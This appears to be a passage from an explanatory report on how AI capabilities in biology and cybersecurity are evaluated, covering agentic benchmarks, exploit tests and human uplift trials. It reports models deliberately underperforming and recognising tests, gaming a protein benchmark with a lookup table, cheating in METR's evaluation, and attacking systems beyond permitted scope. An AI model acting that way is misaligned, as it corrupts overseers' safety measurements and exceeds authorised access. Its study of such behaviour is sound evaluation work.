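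As a partial compromise, Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of 15 especially sensitive prompts in RefusalBench but published a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. A reviewer who later gets access can use the hashes to confirm that these are the same prompts the models saw. Someone independent would still have to read the prompts to judge whether they were well written.

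### Reasoning time, software and repeated attempts

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the user or evaluator can set how much. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving one number per test. If a score is still rising at the highest setting, more reasoning would probably raise it further, but once the curve has flattened, more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to help and evaluators should try better tools or prompts.

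How much extra computing helps varies from task to task. OpenAI's "Pro" models spend more computing on each answer than the standard versions do.

| Test | Standard model | Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology (GPT-5.2) | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Designing DNA sequences (GPT-5.5) | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Finding the protein that binds (GPT-5.5) | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The gain is seven points on questions about rare expertise, about three on the design task, and zero on protein binding. One interpretation is that reasoning helps a model combine facts it already has but cannot make up for an ability it lacks. The first row is less certain than the others because both GPT-5.2 models refused about 16% of the questions and may not have refused the same ones.

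A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software around it that determines whether it can search the web, run programs or keep notes. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology both ways. Without Codex it scored about 54% on VCT and 60% on the Molecular Biology test, practically the same as the best scores OpenAI quotes from SecureBio's testing across all configurations. The harness therefore seems to have added little on question tests, as one would expect when a model answers from knowledge in a single reply. This result can't be assumed to hold for long tasks in which the model has to run programs. The right tools can also help with questions, as they did for every model family that the ProtoPilot study tested on laboratory protocols.

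Repeated attempts are another form of effort. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time succeeds at least once in four tries 59% of the time. The 59% figure is more relevant when the user can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. It is a fair guide for a baker who can try four suggested remedies for a flat loaf in a week, but the 20% figure is more relevant to someone with ingredients for only one loaf.

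### Why developers call their results a lower bound

OpenAI's system cards describe test results as "a lower bound" on what a model can do, because further training, longer runs or different software might bring out more ability. Success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails under the evaluators' conditions might succeed under others. An attacker who spends months on one problem may find better conditions than a team testing a new model before a release deadline.

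OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) also uses this term, but says that the company tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". The two statements are compatible if the upper bound refers to the settings OpenAI offers in its product and the lower bound to anything a user might build around the model.

Only some of the published scores are lower bounds, because others count refusals as successes or are inflated by leaked answers.

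### Deliberate underperformance

Recent models can also underperform on purpose when asked to, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so without being detected. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by 6 points when the model had an incentive to do badly, much less than the 19 points it lost to refusals on the Tacit Knowledge test. Apollo found no drop when the model had no explicit goal that a low score would help it achieve. It also found that the model often recognised that it was being tested, so the model may behave differently outside tests.

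This possibility makes low scores weaker evidence but does not affect high ones, since a model cannot pretend to know an answer it does not have. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have reason to believe the model was trying.

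## Tests in which a model carries out a workflow on a computer

A model can correctly answer every question about a project and still fail to finish it, because it also has to use tools, keep track of files and detect its own mistakes. Evaluators measure these abilities with agentic tests, in which the model works alone for minutes or hours before anyone marks the result. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) consists of ten data-analysis projects in biology. It scores a model's final outputs, the files it produces and how stable its work is when conditions change.

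### How an agentic test works

In the bakers' guild's test, a model has to order the flour for 300 loaves. The evaluators write down the goal and give the model tools, such as a recipe file, a stock list and an order form. They run the test in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from other systems, so that a mistaken order never reaches a real mill. Software passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or attempts. A marking program then checks, for example, whether the flour ordered and the flour in stock are enough for the loaves.

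*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can rebuild published AI tools for biology. Each model had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. A separate machine held the hidden test data and the marking program, so the model could not read the answers or change its own mark.

### How errors add up

If a workflow has n steps, and a model completes each one with probability p independently of the others, it completes all of them with probability pⁿ. A model that succeeds at 90% of single steps completes ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model that scores 90% on single questions could therefore still fail most workflows of that length.

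The figure changes greatly if the model can catch its mistakes. Suppose it notices a failed step with probability d and can try that step once more. Its success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

| Ten steps at 90% each | Success per step | Success on the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 90% | 35% |
| Notices half its failures, one retry | 94.5% | 57% |
| Notices every failure, one retry | 99% | 90% |
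| Notices every failure, two retries | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that can check only the finished product has to start again from the beginning if that product is wrong. Four complete attempts would give it an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, but could take 40 steps. With a reliable check after every step, it would reach a 90% chance of success in about eleven steps on average.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. But a model that misunderstands the goal may fail several steps in the same run, which leaves more runs with no errors. In the extreme case, where every failure falls in the same 10% of runs, the model completes the whole workflow 90% of the time.

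Retries often help less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model that lacks the ability to do a task will fail it again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% within four. Many of Sol's failures therefore seem to have been on tasks that were beyond it. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it was able to solve.

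### Designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot

SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, tests models on three molecular biology tasks that they can do by writing code. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer one. In the second, it writes instructions for a robot that measures and mixes liquids to join such pieces. The third tests whether the model could defeat the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences.

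*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models ten times on each task. A program checked whether the DNA pieces fitted together and met manufacturers' size limits. For the robot task, it used a simulation to check volumes, equipment and the order of operations. Partly correct work earned partial credit, and the scores leave out refusals.

| Model | DNA design | Robot instructions |
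|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | 1.00 |
| Human experts, mean | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Models that did well on one task did not always do well on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came second on DNA design but last among the models on the robot task.

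On the screening task, the best model scored 0.78 and the experts averaged 0.22. Three models refused the task entirely. Liu and colleagues note that models did worst on this task, which has no published protocol, and conclude that models are better at applying documented methods than at solving new problems. In SecureBio's later tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest screening score yet, while the version with safeguards refused the task.

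The models' results against human experts are less impressive than the averages suggest. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task. Every model tested beat the median expert. But on DNA design, the published averages and percentiles are consistent only if seven of the twelve experts scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one scored a perfect 1, so a model could beat the median expert with a little partial credit. The percentiles are also misleading, because Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 put it at the 58th percentile while Qwen3.5's 0.76 put it at the 92nd.

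Trouble with programming probably explains many of the low human scores. Biologists usually design such pieces with dedicated software or by hand, and Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* identifies coding as the area where models most consistently outperformed the experts. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models can write code for biology than that they understand biology better than specialists do.

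Models also make small coding errors. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes submitted a script with faulty indentation. Liu and colleagues corrected such errors in the experts' work before marking it.

To test whether success in a simulation carries over to a laboratory, the team connected OpenAI's o4-mini-high to a real robot in June 2025. The model received webcam photographs of the equipment, the instructions for a commercial kit and a description of where each liquid was. A human assistant ran the model's scripts as written. When a script would not run, the assistant pasted the error message back, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one revision. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

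The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always use the simulator to check its work, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors to it until none were left. A high d in the formula above has this effect. But error messages catch only some mistakes, and a script that runs without errors could still mix the wrong volumes. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The experiment shows that a model's code can work on a physical machine with prepared materials and a person in attendance, but not that a beginner could set up the laboratory.

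### Choosing a tool and using it

Scientists increasingly design proteins with specialised AI tools, which take training to use. A language model that could operate these tools might open them to many more people. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) split a dual-use protein design project into eight steps and added a separate planning task. They withheld the name of the virus, the property to be changed and the details of the scoring.

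Each step starts from the correct result of the one before, so an early mistake does not affect later steps. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the two best models earned full marks.

| Step | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Find the protein's structure | 100% | 100% |
| Prepare the file | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the parts that must not change | 0% | 30% |
| Develop a design strategy | 20% | 30% |
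| Choose a design tool | 100% | 100% |
| Run the tool and select a result | 40% | 50% |
| Choose a tool to check the design | 100% | 100% |
| Rank finished designs | 90% | 60% |

Both models always succeeded at finding information and choosing tools, but were much less reliable at decisions that combine biological theory with evidence. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the eight success rates to estimate success on the whole project, which gives 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. If it never failed the two steps it failed most often, the estimate would rise to 30%, so improving a couple of weak steps could matter more than raising the average.

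Cai and colleagues also credit Gemini 3 Pro with "workflow success", which they define as earning full marks on each step at least once in ten runs. The full marks for different steps can come from different runs. At a 2.7% success rate per attempt, ten complete attempts would have only about a 24% chance of producing at least one success from start to finish.

Claude Sonnet 4's product is zero because it did not earn full marks on one step in any of its ten attempts. Ten failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% on that step, which would make the product 1.9%, close to Gemini's. The estimates for both models are too high as a guide to unaided work because they leave out installing the tools and the chance of following a bad plan for hours. They may be too low in other respects because they require full marks on every step and allow no retries.

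Eleven experts in protein design did three of the tasks. They averaged 0.86 for running the design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.70 for ranking designs, compared with about 0.9 for the two models. On planning they averaged 0.55, and both models scored 0.88. The experts had only an hour to write a plan, and the score rewarded completeness, which favours a model that can write a long, thorough answer in minutes. The seven experts with experience of the tools averaged 0.94 on running the design tool, and the other four averaged 0.72.

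The results also show that a model can fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 on running the design tool because it often stopped before using any tools, but it averaged 0.97 in the runs where it kept going. Software that prompted it to continue might have raised its score greatly.

Cai and colleagues published their results in September 2026, but the two leading models date from 2025. Seven of the fifteen models they tested, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. SecureBio also ran ABLE on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its limited release in June 2026. Sol performed best on every task it attempted, but it refused the high-level planning.

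*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found a similar difference between choosing a tool and using it. The researchers asked seven models which tool performs a given function, and many scored about 80% in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. All seven did worse when they had to make the same kind of choice within a realistic design project, even after allowing for refusals, so recognising when a project needs a tool is evidently harder than knowing what the tool does.

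Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two tools, one that makes predictions about viruses and one that designs proteins. The models often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions sometimes helped, as with a harmless fluorescent protein, but it made many models do worse on another protein. The added detail did not address the mistakes the models were making. An expert user may therefore find it hard to predict what advice a model needs.

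### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers withhold the code of a biological AI tool to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. ReproBAIT, which SecureBio developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how much protection withholding the code gives. A model receives training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that describes a tool, then has to build and train its own version. The model's score is its tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original tool's performance.

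SecureBio's pre-release report gives GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 82%. A later paper by Muthupandiyan and colleagues breaks the results down by tool, which changes how they should be interpreted. The next table shows the averages of three attempts with the full paper.

| Model | Closed-source molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
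| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The first tool generates small molecules and is measured by how many are chemically valid. All four models matched the original, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this task saturated, though a valid molecule is not necessarily useful.

ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape. When the team ran the original training code under the same limits, it reached 89% of the published tool's performance, so Sol did about as well as the original method could in the time available. Claude Opus 5 did better still on this measure. The team attributes scores above 100% to heavy optimisation for a single measure and does not claim that the new tools are better overall.

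RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes. Sol's 99.6% was the highest score on this task, the hardest one, but Sol returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a generator, and 86% to 98% of its outputs were nearly identical to entries in a public database. If this result is counted as zero, Sol's average across the three tools falls from 97% to 63%. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their shapes contained a beta sheet, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100 shapes.

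Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that no model clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. The limits may partly explain this, since the original code scored 0% in the same 12 hours. On the two easier tools, some of the success may come from memory. Another language model reviewed the records of all 72 attempts and flagged 24 for possible recall of details the team had not supplied. Of these, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the tools.

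The full paper raised the average on ProteinMPNN only modestly, from 84.5% to 92.2%, and an abstract alone was enough for the molecular tool. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average. Withholding code therefore gives little protection for simple tools, at least when someone already has suitable training data. The team suggests that controlling data may be a better safeguard.

### Troubleshooting without design

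OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 suggest uneven ability in biology. The GPT-5.6 family passed three of the company's four troubleshooting thresholds in July 2026, but Sol stayed below the threshold on all three tests of protein and DNA design. It scored 7.6% on one of these, the protein-binding test.

One explanation is that models can learn troubleshooting from text, because many papers, manuals and online discussions describe the same ways that experiments go wrong. Whether two particular proteins bind, however, depends on fine details of their shapes, and the answer may not appear in any text. If so, scores on troubleshooting tests are a poor guide to whether a model can help with new designs, and a better guide to how it might help someone follow a known procedure.

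The scoring could also exaggerate the gap. The binding test didn't tell the model how many of the five candidates would bind. If the model had to name exactly the right set, a random choice among the 32 possible sets would succeed 3% of the time, or 12% in four attempts. Sol did no better than that. But under that rule, a model that always named the right candidate along with a wrong one would score zero. The thresholds are also not on a common scale, so missing one and passing another does not measure how far apart the two abilities are.

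In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on binding but had partial success at predicting the effects of mutations, so it may still be able to help design proteins.

### From quiz questions to working exploits

Cybersecurity tests began with questions such as those in WMDP, then borrowed capture-the-flag exercises from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a short text, called the flag, in a deliberately flawed system. Anyone who submits the flag has almost certainly broken into the system, so a computer can mark the exercise instantly. Cybench collects 40 of these exercises from four competitions. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, "essentially saturates" Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

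Newer tests use real software. In an exploit test, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The table gives OpenAI's results without the safeguards it uses in its products. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Test | Flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
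| ExploitGym | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 recently disclosed in V8 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, partly because the tests choose their flaws differently. ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect would let an attacker run their own code. ExploitGym has no such filter, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow this. On that estimate, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks. ExploitGym can still measure further progress, but much less than the score of 42.4% suggests.

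The two tests are also scored differently. ExploitBench awards credit for up to 16 levels of control over the software, while ExploitGym gives credit only if the model runs its own code. A model that often gains some control without running its own code would look much stronger on ExploitBench.

The third test, which OpenAI built to avoid leaked answers, uses flaws disclosed over the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0%, down from 100% on the earlier test. The drop suggests that familiarity had inflated the earlier score but doesn't prove it, because some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, and a test with only 20 flaws has a margin of error of about 21 points.

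Sol's score of 5.5% is misleadingly low. OpenAI explains that the test stopped each run after 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits. Astra beats that higher score by 27.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error for the difference. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the turn limit made it look larger.

### Longer attacks and real products

Before the newer tests appeared, saturation had hidden a large difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two looked alike because their scores were close to the ceiling on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including harder ones, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The 90% ranges were wide, at three to thirteen months for Mythos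 Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. An attacker also has to find flaws, and in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received large amounts of free computing, so the rise may reflect the extra computing as much as the model's ability. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

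Evaluators have also begun to test whole operations. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests that the security company Irregular uses. The simplest contains separate, well-defined challenges. CyScenarioBench requires a model to carry an operation through several stages. Only complete runs count, so the risk of failure compounds across stages, as in the calculation for ten steps. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%. If every scenario had ten independent stages, the success rate per stage would only have to rise from 84% to 90% to more than double the share of completed runs, from 16.6% to 36.7%.

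The third set, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware. Irregular gives the model an objective but doesn't tell it where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so this is stronger evidence of ability than a perfect score on known flaws. It is harder to turn into a score, however, because when a model finds nothing in a real product, evaluators can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach.

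### What automatic marking gains and misses

A marking program applies the same rules to every model and can mark hundreds of runs overnight, whereas Ackerman and colleagues needed 15 experts to rate one model's answers. Evaluators can therefore repeat each task to measure how reliably a model completes it. The program can also check a result, such as whether a script runs or a tool works on new data, instead of judging a description of how to achieve it.

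These advantages don't prevent saturation, because an automatic test still has a fixed set of tasks, some of which may be impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, which has 1,507 past software flaws, are too vague to identify the intended flaw. Automatic marking may also speed up saturation, because developers can use the same instant feedback to train models. Axios reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the security company Armadin combined extra training with human expertise and passed every public cybersecurity benchmark in four weeks.

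A marking program also passes any result that satisfies its check, even if the model didn't do the task as intended. Sol passed a measure of protein quality with a lookup table instead of the required generator. In OpenAI's test of recent flaws, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Such a success shows at least as much ability as the intended one, but it doesn't measure what the test was designed to measure. ExploitGym guards against this by having a language model judge whether an exploit used the specified flaw, which brings back some of the subjectivity that automatic marking was meant to remove.

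Cheating can make a score meaningless. According to R&D World, the independent evaluation organisation METR found so much cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before launch that it could not produce a score. In a separate OpenAI test based on ExploitGym, Sol went beyond the system it had permission to attack 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Evaluators often discover such behavior only by reading the record of what the model did, which takes a long time when a run lasts twelve hours.

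## Trials of novices on written and computer-based tasks

In an agentic test, the model does the whole task. A person planning harm with a chatbot's help would do much of the work themselves, so the result would also depend on how well they used the chatbot. An uplift trial accounts for this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing their work.

A person can fail at a task even when the model they are using can give a good answer. A beginner in the bakers' guild may describe a flat loaf badly, pick the wrong one of four causes that the model suggests, or change the recipe incorrectly. But people can also improve on a model's answer by noticing an error, asking a follow-up question or consulting a second model.

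Let m be the share of questions that a model answers correctly by itself, k the chance that a person keeps a right answer, and r the chance that they correct a wrong one. The person's score with the model is then

S = m × k + (1 − m) × r.

Someone who copies every answer from the model keeps all the right ones (k = 1) and corrects none of the wrong ones (r = 0), so they get the model's own score, m. If m is 50%, someone who keeps 70% of the right answers and corrects 10% of the wrong ones scores 40%, less than if they had copied every answer.

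### The trials of 2024

RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in 2024 in which people did written work on biological threats. RAND's trial had 36 participants, from novices to experts, and found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. One of the two models tested slightly raised the plans' scores and the other slightly lowered them. Participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered their work.

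OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

Later trials used stronger models, often without refusals, and found clear improvements on written tasks.

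### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology, and over two months they answered written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Because the same people worked in both conditions, differences in general ability should largely cancel out. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most did a single coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

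People in the model condition could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most written questions to 13 hours for a virology design project. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer and how confident they were in it.

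The tasks came from SecureBio's question tests and ABC-Bench, the biology questions in LAB-Bench, a very hard general test called Humanity's Last Exam, and the design project. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Tasks | Internet only | With models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
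| Molecular Biology | 40 | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 1 | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Virology design project | 1 | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

After statistical adjustment, novices' overall accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of its probability:

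odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Here p₀ is accuracy without models and p₁ is accuracy with them. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. For a group that starts at 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models. The improvement is large even at the lower end, though most answers were still wrong.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, all but the virology design project, where the two groups' scores were statistically similar. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind that project, and they suspect this removed much of the model's advantage because nobody had to search for the key source. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding information rather than reasoning about it. The evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the project, split between two conditions, and their instructions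 accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for one part.

Four of the sets had an expert baseline, and novices with models scored above it on three of them. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, while experts had 15 to 30. The samples were also small. On 60 questions, a score of 27.7% has a margin of error of about 11 points, twice the novices' lead over the experts. On the Human Pathogen test, the margin is about 15 points and the lead is 10. The trial therefore shows that models brought novices to roughly the experts' level on these questions, but not which group was better. On both tests, the gap between novices with and without models is much larger than the margin of error.

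### Why models often did better alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and on most of the tests with available data, the best model scored higher than novices who had models to help them. The gap was widest on the Molecular Biology test, where the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. By the formula above, the novices kept at most about half of the right answers such a model would have given, and fewer if they corrected any of its wrong ones.

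Some of that loss probably occurred before the novices saw an answer, because some of the models they used were weaker than the best and they chose how to phrase each question. But they also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. When novices with models reported 100% confidence, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Many tried to check the models' answers, but people who don't know the subject have little basis for choosing between two confident explanations, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

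Under all-or-nothing scoring, a user who doubts a correct answer and changes one statement in it loses all the credit. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception, since novices with models beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when a task is open-ended. This is plausible, but the result only weakly supports it. A score on 18 questions has a margin of error of about 21 points, and some participants had found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

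A model's score on a static test was usually higher than what the novices in this trial achieved with the model's help, but it is not an upper bound for users in general. A person who learns to paste in the whole question and accept the reply will get the model's score without knowing any biology, and one who can also correct some of its errors will exceed it. People's results on written questions may therefore rise as they get used to working with models, even if the models stay the same.

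Copying a model's answer works only when someone has already written the question, so in a real project the model's score could overstate what a user can do with it, even if the user trusts it completely. The score could also understate what a skilled user can do by asking follow-up questions for days. Static scores are therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what people can do with a model, and the size of the error depends on the user.

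### How far the results extend

The written results depend on only ten people. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a strong motive. But some had experience testing language models and writing prompts, which most novices lack. The alternating design may also have understated the uplift, because what people learned from a model on one task could have helped them on the next task they did without it.

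Participants knew which condition they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Knowing they had no model may by itself have made some people give up sooner or feel less confident. The tasks were benchmark questions, with a clear problem and a fixed answer. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but this figure should be treated with particular caution. They obtained it by having a language model label participants' written comments, and they counted anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as having had none. The same labelling recorded refusals by a model in 22% of cases in the internet-only condition, where participants had no model. The percentages also fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so some people were probably counted more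 than once. Many of the questions concern ordinary laboratory work, which is unlikely to trigger safeguards.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Other trials have asked participants for a complete plan instead of answers to set questions. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

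By 2026 Anthropic was testing people with much more training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours of working time to write a full protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", requirements that would each make the whole procedure fail if missed. The model also produced five protocols by itself, using software tools. Both tests used a helpful-only version of the model.

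| Condition | People or runs | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that those with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols. According to published readings of the chart in the card, the average score was about 64% of the points with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 68% for the model alone and 27% for a control group, probably the separate one from the Opus 4.5 trial. Participants in that earlier trial had four days instead of three to fit in their hours, so small differences between it and the later groups mean little.

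A biologist could therefore earn nearly two-thirds of the points with a protocol that was certain to fail. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. If failures are independent and equally likely at each gate, an average of 4.3 failures means that a protocol passes each gate 76% of the time and all 18 only 0.7% of the time (0.76¹⁸). Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. At an average of 1.8, about 15% of protocols would pass every gate on the same assumptions. These percentages would be lower if most protocols fail at the same few gates, and higher if the failures are concentrated in a few very poor protocols.

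Like Zhang and colleagues' novices, the biologists seem to have added little to the model's own work. The protocols the model wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists who used it, though five runs are too few to show that it did better alone.

In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which may leave a user with a longer and more convincing version of a bad plan.

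### Results for later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a similar exercise with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, Anthropic found significant uplift for seven chemists using the model compared with three using only the internet. The comparison group was so small that one unusually weak chemist could have changed the result considerably.

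Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 can replace specialist knowledge came from a beneficial task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

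If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places 20% of the time, so the ranking fits Anthropic's interpretation but doesn't show that generalists were better. It also doesn't show that the model closed the gap, because every team had the model and nobody knows how far apart the teams would have been without it. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests a very large time saving, but nobody measured how long the work would take without AI.

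Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, using two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

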